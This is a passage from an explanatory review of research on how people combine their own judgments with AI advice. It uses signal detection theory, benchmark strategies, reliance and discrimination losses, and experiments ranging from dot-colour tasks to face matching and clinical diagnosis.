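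$$d'_{\text{team}} \approx \sqrt{d_{\text{person}}'^{\,2} + d_{\text{AI}}'^{\,2} - 0.3\,d'_{\text{person}}\,d'_{\text{AI}}}$$

For the example above, with values of 1 and 2.07, it gives 2.16. The exact calculation gives 2.12.

Meyer and Kuchar then varied how far the person moves the criterion, as a proportion of the ideal shift. Moving it too little makes performance more like that of a person without an aid, and moving it too far makes it more like that of the aid alone. Each mistake is therefore harmful only when it brings the team's performance closer to that of its weaker member, so ignoring a poor aid or copying an excellent one barely lowers performance.

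### Simpler strategies as benchmarks

People may not use criteria at all. For example, they might defer to the AI some of the time. Researchers have therefore calculated how well several other strategies would work, to find out what people do and to help designers predict how well a person will perform with an aid.

*Optimal weighting* is the most efficient method. The AI must share its evidence as a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the person must average this number with their own evidence, weighting each in proportion to its source's d′. The team's d′ is then √((d′ of the person)² + (d′ of the AI)²). *Uniform weighting* gives both the same weight, so the team's d′ is (d′ of the person + d′ of the AI)/√2.

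The other strategies need only a yes-or-no answer. Under *best decides*, whichever of the two has the higher d′ makes every decision. Under the *either-yes* rule, the team says "yes" if the person or the AI does. Pollack and Madans proposed this rule in 1964 in an equivalent form, that the team says "no" only if both do. Under *probability matching*, the person resolves disagreements by adopting the AI's answer with a probability equal to the AI's accuracy, here 85%. Under *coin flip*, they adopt it half the time.

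The team's hit rate under the last two is a weighted average of the two individual hit rates, and the same goes for false alarms. With coin flip, for example, someone who is right 69% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time are together right 77% of the time. For the 85% accurate AI, the benchmarks are:

| Strategy | Team d′ (accuracy), person's d′ = 1 | Team d′ (accuracy), person's d′ = 2 |
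|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 2.30 (87.5%) | 2.88 (92.5%) |
| Uniform weighting | 2.17 (86.1%) | 2.88 (92.5%) |
| Ideal contingent criterion | 2.12 (85.5%) | 2.64 (90.7%) |
| Best decides | 2.07 (85.0%) | 2.07 (85.0%) |
| Either-yes | 1.90 (77.1%) | 2.55 (84.6%) |
| Probability matching | 1.88 (82.6%) | 2.06 (84.9%) |
| Coin flip | 1.48 (77.1%) | 2.04 (84.6%) |

The either-yes rule has a much higher d′ than coin flip but exactly the same accuracy, because its strong bias toward "yes" cancels the benefit of its better discrimination. The last column also shows that best decides, probability matching and coin flip lead to almost the same result when the person is almost as good as the AI. An experiment can distinguish these three rules only if one partner is clearly better than the other.

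### Three experiments with coloured dots

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people with all seven benchmarks. In three experiments, they asked 113 adults to imagine that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of randomly placed orange and blue dots, 52% in one colour and 48% in the other, and participants judged which colour was more common. After practice, they judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, in an order that varied between participants. They were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each image whether their own answer was correct.

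In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third experiment also kept a score, with five points added for each right answer and five subtracted for each wrong one.

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, from roughly 2.2 to 2.7. The aid's own d′ was 3, so participants would have done better by copying it. The pooled results compare with the benchmarks as follows:

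| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | +0.69 |
| Either-yes | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest to predicting participants' performance, and the 95% interval for its error just includes zero. But participants weren't matching probabilities. Someone who did so would adopt the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements, accepting almost all advice, right or wrong, and so would have a far more extreme criterion than these participants did. Participants reached a similar d′ by overriding more of the aid's errors and more of its correct answers. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can still use probability matching as a rough forecast of how well people will do.

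To find out what participants were doing, Bartlett and McCarley fitted more flexible models to the individual responses. Two fitted about equally well. In the first, participants moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, to −0.54 after one answer from the aid and +0.60 after the other, when the ideal was ±1.19. In the second, each participant deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first model because it implied a consistent tendency across people, though they call that conclusion tentative. An experiment could distinguish the models by testing whether people override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, as the first predicts, or equally often regardless of its strength, as the second predicts.

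In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of a task with numerical readings. A mixture of the two models, in which people choose randomly between the strategies on each trial, fitted the data better than either model alone.

A calculation from the 2017 results also suggests that a sluggish criterion accounts for only about half of the shortfall from ideal use. Someone with a d′ of 2.2 who moved the criterion by only 0.57 each way would reach a team d′ of about 3.0 with this aid. Ideal use would give about 3.3, and participants reached about 2.7. Deferring at random on some trials would explain part of the rest, as would criteria that vary from trial to trial or person to person.

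### Why the aid's confidence made no difference

The numbers in the first and third experiments could have been very useful. In the model that generated them, an "Orange" with a strength of 2.14 was right about 99.8% of the time, but one with a strength of 0.2 only about 65%. An ideal user would have accepted the first almost regardless of the image and relied mostly on their own judgment for the second. Participants knew only that a higher number meant a more reliable answer, but even a crude rule, such as deferring to high numbers and ignoring low ones, would have helped.

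There is no credible sign that they did this. The aid improved d′ slightly more in the second experiment, without the numbers, than in the first. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.27 to 0.41, so the numbers could have added as much as 0.27. Perfect use of the numbers would have added roughly 0.31, the difference between optimal weighting and the ideal contingent criterion. This is slightly more than 0.27, so the data rule out perfect use but not a modest benefit.

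The format of the aid's judgments doesn't seem to cause the inefficiency. Three further experiments in Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), presented the judgments as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, words, or words combined with positions on the screen. Performance was highly inefficient with every format.

### Better aids and harder tasks

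If people move their criterion too little, they should do worst, relative to the ideal, when the ideal shift is largest. That happens when the AI is accurate or the person's own evidence is weak. The table shows the accuracy of a hypothetical user who always moves the criterion by 0.5, whatever the AI's accuracy, beside that of an ideal user:

| AI accuracy | Ideal, d′ = 1 | Fixed shift, d′ = 1 | Ideal, d′ = 2 | Fixed shift, d′ = 2 |
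|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| 85% | 85.5% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| 96% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 96.6% | 92.4% |

The less able user is almost perfectly efficient with the 60% accurate AI, because a shift of 0.5 happens to be about right, but loses 13 percentage points by making the same shift with the 96% accurate AI.

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% reliable aids improved discrimination. But people came close to ideal use only with the 60% reliable aid, and became highly inefficient as reliability rose. The ideal strategy with an aid near chance is to ignore it, so people who underuse all aids come close to the ideal with a poor one by accident.

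In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) extended the test by also varying difficulty. They assigned 127 people to easier or harder tasks with aids of different reliability, and compared each person's performance with ideal use of the aid. Performance was below the ideal throughout, and the gap was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. They concluded that people do not increase their dependence enough when an aid gets better or a task gets harder.

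*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* seems to contradict this. It reports that people processed information more efficiently when an aid helped with a difficult task, at least when each type of aid had its own block of trials. But it compared aided performance with unaided performance, not with ideal use. Both findings can be true because an aid can help most on the tasks where people fall furthest short of using it ideally. With the 85% accurate AI, the fixed-shift user in the table gains 10 points over working alone if their d′ is 1 and only about 6 if it is 2, but falls much further short of the ideal when their d′ is 1.

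Another laboratory measured the criterion shifts directly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" products by their length. By changing how much the two sets of lengths overlapped, they could set how hard the task was, so that an ideal observer would have a d′ of either 1 or 2.3. Each student used a weaker and a stronger aid with the same two values. The shift in the table is the distance between the student's two criteria:

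| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal shift | Observed shift | Ideal team d′ | Observed team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students responded to the stronger aid, but not enough. With that aid, those with the harder task moved their criteria only about half as far as they should have and reached a d′ of 2.0, when copying the aid would have given them 2.3. In the third row, the average shift was exactly right, but the team's d′ was still 0.2 below the ideal. Either something other than the average criterion lowered performance, or students judged the rectangles less well than the design assumed.

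### Why people underuse good advice

People underuse AI advice partly because ideal use requires knowing how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are themselves and how strong their evidence is in the present case. But people make similar errors without any AI. Meyer and Kuchar list studies of factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection in which people adjusted their decision criteria too little to how common the signal was or how serious the errors were. Underuse of AI advice may therefore be one instance of a general reluctance to let background probabilities override what one sees.

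Overconfidence or distrust could also explain this. One popular account is that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and rely on whichever is greater. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this account with 80 students, who judged bars on a screen as "intact" or "faulty", first alone and then with an aid. Their average d′ alone was 1.79. Half had a good aid with a d′ of 2.6, and half had a poor one with a d′ of 1.05. During the main blocks, half of each group learned after every decision whether it was right.

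| | Good aid, feedback | Good aid, no feedback | Poor aid, feedback | Poor aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion shift after red cue | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Criterion shift after green cue | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Team d′ | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.60 |

Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its green cues (r = 0.31), but their confidence in their own judgment did not predict how they used it. Feedback led them to follow the good aid more without increasing their trust in it. Neither result fits the idea that people weigh trust against confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the task as teamwork. People who see the task as theirs and the aid as an assistant may feel they should contribute something even when the aid is better, and take some of its advice even when it is worse. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

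The contingent criterion model doesn't support Wiczorek and Meyer's further conclusion that students overused the poor aid and should have ignored it. Ideal use of the poor aid would have meant shifting the criterion by about 0.47 after each cue, and would have raised d′ from 1.79 to nearly 2. The students' average shifts were close to that with feedback and smaller without it, so on average they did not give the aid too much weight. Students with the good aid and feedback also shifted their criteria by almost exactly the ideal amount, 1.23, but reached a d′ of only 2.48 out of a possible 2.8 or so. Differences between students explain some of this loss, because the average shift can be right even when some students shift too far and others not far enough.

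The rest may come from people judging cases less carefully with an aid, since they have less reason to look closely once they have seen an answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who updates their beliefs after the advice and then chooses how much further evidence to gather, at a cost. Advice can make decisions worse if it discourages someone from gathering more valuable evidence, but the paper proves that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states and the information costs belong to a standard class. Saving effort rationally in this way would therefore not explain why students with the poor aid did worse than they had alone. Fatigue might explain it, since they judged 60 bars without the aid and 200 with it.

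### From coloured dots to modern AI

These experiments differ from most real uses of AI. The tasks have two possible answers, the evidence is simple, and participants are mostly students with no experience of the job. Participants also get frequent feedback and often know how accurate the aid is, which ought to make the aid easier to use well than it would be at work.

People also underuse aids in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three airport security experiments in which people searched X-ray images of bags for a knife with a 93% reliable aid. Their performance was closest to that of the coin flip model, so they used the aid even less efficiently than people had in the dots task. Changing when the advice appeared, how common knives were or how certain people were of what they were looking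 for made little difference.

Face matching, in which a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual, gives a similar result with advice based on a real algorithm. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock and found that people with a facial recognition aid performed closest to the least efficient benchmarks. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report that 101 of those participants were right 75.8% of the time alone and 85.0% of the time with an aid that was right 97.6% of the time. The Coin flip benchmark would have given 86.7%. The researchers had added errors that the real algorithm did not make, so these experiments reproduce the accuracy of such a system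 better than the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Carragher and colleagues also found large differences between people. Among the 101, those who said they would choose a computer as their partner next time had gained 12.9 percentage points from the aid, while those who would choose a human had gained 5.6. They answered after the task, so good experiences with the aid may have caused the preference. In a new experiment, the researchers asked 160 people about trust before and after they used a 95% accurate aid. People who trusted the aid more relative to themselves gained more, but even those who trusted it did worse on average than the aid alone, though a few people reached 100%.

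Most of these participants were novices, and experts may have less to gain. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. The aid significantly improved novices' detection but not the screeners'. The difference between the two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so it is only weak evidence that expertise affects the benefit. Screeners may gain less even if they use the aid well, because someone who is already better than an aid can gain little from it.

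The broadest evidence on current AI classifiers comes from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. If people had always switched to the AI's answer, their accuracy would have risen by about 8 percentage points. At their actual switching rates, it rose by between 4 and 5 points. For someone with a d′ of 1, a criterion shift of 0.35 would roughly reproduce those switching rates, as calculated earlier. The ideal shift for that person with a 77% accurate AI is 1.21, more than three times as large.

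Berger and colleagues also found that people do not seem to adapt their use of advice to their own ability. Less able people had more to gain from accepting advice, but their response bias did not differ systematically from that of more able people. The clearest case is a set of hotel reviews, some of them fake, which people judged correctly 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People could have done much better by accepting the advice more often, even with no skill at judging it.

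The Paderborn participants fit the same pattern. Their unaided d′ was 0.95 and the labels they saw were right about 80% of the time, so their ideal criterion was about −1.46. To maximize their accuracy, they should have accepted roughly 84% of wrong labels. Their actual criterion was around −0.47, and they accepted only 45%. The AI's accuracy changed during the session, but even someone who knew its accuracy in each block should have accepted about 60%.

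However, the ideal may be too demanding in realistic tasks because it assumes that people and the AI make independent errors. When both find the same cases hard, even perfect use of the advice improves accuracy less, so part of the measured shortfall may be impossible to close. The accuracy of the AI alone is a safer benchmark because it doesn't depend on that assumption. People who do worse than the AI alone, as in the dots and face-matching experiments, could have improved by copying it.

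As AI becomes more accurate, the best way to use it gets closer to copying its answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people to catch its mistakes. Carragher and colleagues note that the best face recognition algorithms are now more than 99.9% accurate on high-quality images. If someone with the average ability of their 101 participants (a d′ of about 1.4) used such an algorithm with the sole aim of being right as often as possible, they would catch about one in 90,000 of its errors. The normal model is unreliable this far into the tails, but the person would clearly accept almost every error. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend pairing people with an aid only when the two use different information or different ways of deciding, and otherwise giving the task to whichever is better.

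## Separating the wrong amount of reliance from reliance in the wrong cases

When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, it would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers, so the people seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes of such teams often blame over-reliance, because people accepted so much wrong advice. Guo and colleagues traced this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI only when it is right.

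### Fake hotel reviews and the contradiction

One of Guo and colleagues' examples is an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They had 800 genuine hotel reviews and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for testing. Other online workers each judged 20 of the test reviews, for 5 cents a review plus 2 cents for each right answer. There were 80 people in each group, and the groups received different help:

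| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and AI's label | 61.9% |
| Label and similar example reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

Participants with the heatmap gave the AI's answer for 78.7% of reviews. Together with their accuracy, this determines how often they accepted right labels (H) and wrong labels (F):

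$$0.87H + 0.13F = 0.787, \qquad 0.87H + 0.13(1 - F) = 0.725$$

The solution is an H of about 79% and an F of about 74%, which give a d′ of 0.18 and a c of −0.73. These people accepted three-quarters of the wrong labels and rejected a fifth of the right ones. In every 100 reviews, they lost about 18 correct answers by rejecting right labels and gained about 3 by rejecting wrong ones. They would have been right 14.5 percentage points more often if they had accepted every label, even though their pattern of acceptance looks like over-reliance.

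The usual definition causes this confusion because it judges each decision by how it turned out. Someone who follows an AI that is 95% likely to be right has made a good choice, even in the one case in 20 where the AI is wrong. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, although following a wrong AI is a small error of judgment if the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's, and a large one if the person's answer was much more likely to be right.

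### Reference points for a person's performance

Guo and colleagues instead compare people, as they did for the rearrest experiment, with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. Each decision earns a payoff, which may simply be one point for a right answer. They then define the following quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the final decision is the AI's answer. Over-reliance and under-reliance mean a level above or below the ideal decision-maker's.
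- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the better of two average payoffs, one from always following the AI and one from always following the person. It requires no judgment about individual cases.
- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, and chooses whichever is more likely to pay off.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the best payoff that the ideal decision-maker could get at the real person's reliance level. To calculate it, rank the disagreements by how much the AI's answer is expected to improve on the person's, and follow the AI from the top of the list until the reliance level is reached.

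If B is the payoff that the person actually earned, the two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are divided by the most that anyone could gain over the baseline by choosing case by case whether to follow the AI. The two losses add up to more than 1 when the person does worse than the baseline.

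### An example with 100 disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right with probability 0.8 in 60 of the cases and 0.3 in the other 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 cases and the person in the 40, and expects 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. Always following the AI gives 48 + 12 = 60, and always following the person gives 40. The baseline is therefore 60, and the most anyone could expect to gain over it is 16.

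User D follows the AI in a random 60% of cases. User E follows it in the 60 cases where it is usually right and in 15 of the others. User F follows it in a random 75% of cases.

| | Follows AI in | Right answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| User D | 60 | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24 (1.50) |
| User E | 75 | 70 | 70 | 6 (0.38) | 0 |
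| User F | 75 | 55 | 70 | 6 (0.38) | 15 (0.94) |

Losses are measured in right answers, with the values from the formulas in brackets. User D relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases, so all of D's loss is discrimination loss. All of User E's loss is reliance loss, because E accepts the AI's answer in 15 extra cases where the person's own answer was better.

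The ideal decision-maker also accepts wrong advice in 12 of these cases and rejects right advice in 12. The usual definition would count these as 12 instances of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, even though the decision-maker used the available information perfectly.

However, a person with a reliance loss of zero can still benefit from changing how often they rely on the AI. User D can't tell when the AI is right, and would get 60 right answers instead of 52 by always following it. A reliance level of 60% is ideal only for someone who can pick out the 60 cases where the AI is right. The contingent criterion model from the previous section avoids this problem because it sets the ideal reliance level according to the person's own discrimination. An evaluator who finds a large discrimination loss should therefore also check whether a simple rule, such as always following the AI, would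 recover part of it.

### Little room for improvement, and plenty

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel-review data and found that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Unaided people were right 51% of the time, so their answers contain almost no information about which of the AI's labels are wrong. Even an ideal decision-maker could do little better than copy the AI, so the experiment could not show whether people and an AI together can outperform either alone.

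Guo and colleagues also found that people who saw the heatmap and people who read that the AI was 87% accurate had similar reliance losses, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the accuracy statement helped people work out when the AI's answer was better than their own. This is doubtful, because the statement was the same for every review. The difference in accuracy between the groups is also only 2.1 percentage points, or about 1.3 standard errors if the 1,600 judgments in each group are independent, so it may be due to chance.

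Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies of AI explanations, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people. To leave more room for improvement, their experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* used questions on which the two were about equally accurate. One of the three tasks used 20 four-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test. The AI, a language model trained on similar questions, got 13 right (65%), and people in a pilot study averaged 67%.

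About 100 online workers in each condition answered all 20 questions. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence beside each question. Three other groups also saw written arguments for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two depending on its confidence. Participants earned 30 cents for each right answer, plus bonuses for passing 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy.

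In every condition where Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help, those people did better than the AI alone and better than people without help. People shown only the AI's answer and confidence were 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. An argument for the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI.

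Guo and colleagues confirmed that people in every condition relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this over-reliance lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the benchmark was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either this loss or the loss from over-reliance. This suggests that making people generally more sceptical would have helped less than showing them which answers to doubt.

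A person can rely on an AI more than is ideal and lose little if the extra acceptances are in cases where the choice hardly matters. On a question with four options, for example, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Accepting the AI's answer then raises the reliance level but doesn't change the payoff.

### How the losses compare with d′ and c

Reliance loss and discrimination loss sound like c and d′, but they measure different things. For the users in the example:

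| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| User D | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| User E | 87.5% | 56% | 0.99 | −0.65 |
| User F | 75% | 75% | 0 | −0.67 |

D and F correctly have a d′ of 0, but E has a lower d′ than the ideal decision-maker despite having no discrimination loss. This is because the equal-variance normal model doesn't fit a world with only two kinds of case, so d′ changes as E accepts more advice. Discrimination loss and reliance loss don't depend on the shape of the evidence distributions. A person has no discrimination loss if they are anywhere on the ideal decision-maker's ROC curve, and no reliance loss if they also accept the same share of advice as the ideal decision-maker.

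Payoffs also show whether an error matters. Suppose that in the group of 40 cases the AI is right with probability 0.48 instead of 0.3. The ideal decision-maker still follows the AI in only 60 cases. Someone who follows it in all 100 relies on it 40 percentage points too often in both versions, but loses 16 right answers in the original and only 1.6 in the new one.

Dividing by R − R₀ hides this advantage. In both versions, always following the AI is the baseline strategy, so the formula gives a reliance loss of 1 whether the person loses 16 answers or 1.6. When the possible gain over the baseline is close to zero, as with the hotel reviews, small shortfalls produce very large ratios. Evaluators should therefore also report the losses in payoff units.

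Calculating the losses also takes more data than calculating d′ and c, including the person's own answer to each case and an estimate of the ideal. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler method that requires neither. It distinguishes the quantity of reliance, which is the share of all advice that people accept, from its quality, which is how much of the acceptance and rejection is correct. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts 60% of its answers to yes-or-no questions at random is right in 56% of cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Accepting 90% at random raises this to 74%. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept more advice can therefore look as if it improves their judgment. However, this method doesn't measure how much better people could have done with the information they had.

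### Estimating the ideal

To calculate the benchmark, a researcher has to know how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each kind of case. This is hard when every case is a different text or image. If a review appears only once in the data, the researcher can see whether an answer about it was right, but not how likely it was to be right.

Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as a complete description of the world, so the ideal decision-maker knows in advance whether the AI is right about each review. This overfits because it treats chance outcomes as predictable. For the lower bound, they group similar cases by computer and let the ideal decision-maker see only which group a case belongs to. They choose the number of groups by checking the results on held-out data, because too few groups discard useful information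 and too many cause overfitting.

These choices affect both the size of the loss and its type. This is how user D would look under three benchmarks, with losses in right answers:

| What the ideal decision-maker can distinguish | Benchmark | D's reliance loss | D's discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both groups merged) | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| The two groups | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Every single case | 100 | 0 | 48 |

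If the groups are merged, the ideal strategy is to follow the AI every time, so D's only fault is relying on it too little. If the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome of every case, D's discrimination loss doubles. By that standard, even the true ideal strategy, which gets 76 answers right, would have a discrimination loss of 24.

Overfitting could therefore produce a result like the one Guo and colleagues found for the law-school questions, with little reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. They used the upper bound for their main results but reached the same conclusions with grouped cases, which makes overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out. There were only 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on seven. If the researchers split the answers at random, the same questions appear in both parts of the data, so the check can't detect a benchmark that fits only those questions.

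Another weakness is that both experiments used a concurrent design, which doesn't record what each participant would have answered without the AI. The analysis has to substitute answers that unaided people gave to the same questions. Someone who ignores the AI but gives the same answer as the AI then counts as relying on it whenever the substituted answer is different. This can make people's reliance look more haphazard than it was.

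### Whether a person could reach the ideal

A critic could object that the ideal decision-maker uses information that no person could extract. If user D cannot see what separates the 60 cases from the 40, it seems unfair to blame D for failing to separate them. The objection also affects the remedy, because an evaluator using a benchmark of 76 would try to teach D which cases to trust, while one using a benchmark of 60 would tell D to follow the AI every time.

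Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give a partial answer in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, arguing that researchers should define the ideal decision by what participants were shown and told, not by how each case turned out. Taking an umbrella after a forecast of likely rain is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided, including how the researchers would score each choice.

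On this view, failing to extract available information is still a loss, but it need not be a failure of reasoning. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. *Prior loss* comes from starting with wrong beliefs, for example about how often the AI is right. *Receiver loss* comes from not taking in what the display contains, perhaps because of the limits of human vision. *Updating loss* comes from combining new information badly with earlier beliefs, and *optimization loss* comes from choosing badly given the resulting beliefs.

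Lai and Tan's experiment may show a receiver loss. They told some groups that the AI was only 50% accurate, which makes it worthless for a yes-or-no question. These groups still followed it more than people who had read nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being correct 5 out of 10 times, people followed the AI about 10% less. The explanation added no new information, so many participants apparently had not understood the original statement.

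This reply works if an evaluator uses the losses to measure how much better the decisions could be. It doesn't justify calling people irrational, because few experiments give participants enough information to identify the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

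The two reanalysed experiments have similar gaps. Lai and Tan showed participants three training reviews, far too few to learn which kinds of review the AI gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants could earn extra money by passing certain accuracy levels, whereas Guo and colleagues' reanalysis gave one point for each right answer. Someone just below a bonus level might sensibly gamble on an unlikely answer, which the reanalysis would count as a mistake. The large discrimination loss on the law-school questions is therefore better evidence that there is room to improve when people rely on the AI than that their judgment is biased.

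Researchers can test the objection more easily by identifying which information people leave unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a way to calculate how much the ideal payoff would rise if a piece of information were added to what people's decisions already reflect. If a visible feature of the case has a high value by this measure, people could try to learn to use it. If most of the gap comes from patterns that nobody can see, better training is unlikely to close it.

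### Conditions for outperforming both the person and the AI

A reliance loss or discrimination loss can exist even in a team that outperforms both of its members, as with the law-school questions. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a team achieves this, which they call synergy. Assume that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Synergy then occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

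- *Human correction*: when the person overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than the person is.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the person switches to the AI's answer, the person's own answer was wrong more often than the AI's.

The proof is a count of right answers. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a right answer each time the person overrides a wrong one and loses a right answer each time the person overrides a right one. The same reasoning applies to the team's gain over the person alone. If people sometimes change an answer the AI agrees with, the count must also include the gains and losses from those changes. We can therefore use the conditions to identify where a team's gain comes from, but not to predict whether a new team will achieve one.

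Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their counts also give the acceptance rates in disagreements:

| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
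| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Only the last three teams achieved synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed to correct it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it.

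The four unsuccessful teams seem to have failed because clinicians overrode the AI too often, not because they deferred to it. When the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time. But they also rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes.

In the ECG study, the AI was right in 173 of 256 disagreements, and clinicians chose the right answer in 142 of the 256. Their acceptance rates give a d′ of 0.83. If the equal-variance model holds, the best criterion at that d′ would have given about 183 right answers, more than the 173 from always following the AI. The clinicians could therefore have achieved synergy by relying on the AI more, without getting better at telling when it was right.

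Synergy also doesn't measure discrimination. When clinicians and the AI disagreed, the clinicians' d′ was 0.62 in the endoscopy study of lesions and 0.34 in the study of colitis, but only the colitis team achieved synergy. The clinicians judging colitis were more accurate than their AI, so keeping their own answers hurt their accuracy less. More than half of their small gain over working alone came from cases in which they changed an answer the AI had agreed with. A second look at the case might have produced part of that gain without any advice.

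*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead derives conditions for synergy from the AI's quality and how much its information overlaps with the person's, allowing for people who misuse the AI's information. If the overlap is large, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because misuse does more harm than the advice does good, while a very strong AI does better alone. Synergy is then possible only if the AI's quality falls between two thresholds, and this range narrows as the overlap grows. If the overlap is small, there is no lower threshold, so even a weak AI can help if it has information the person lacks.

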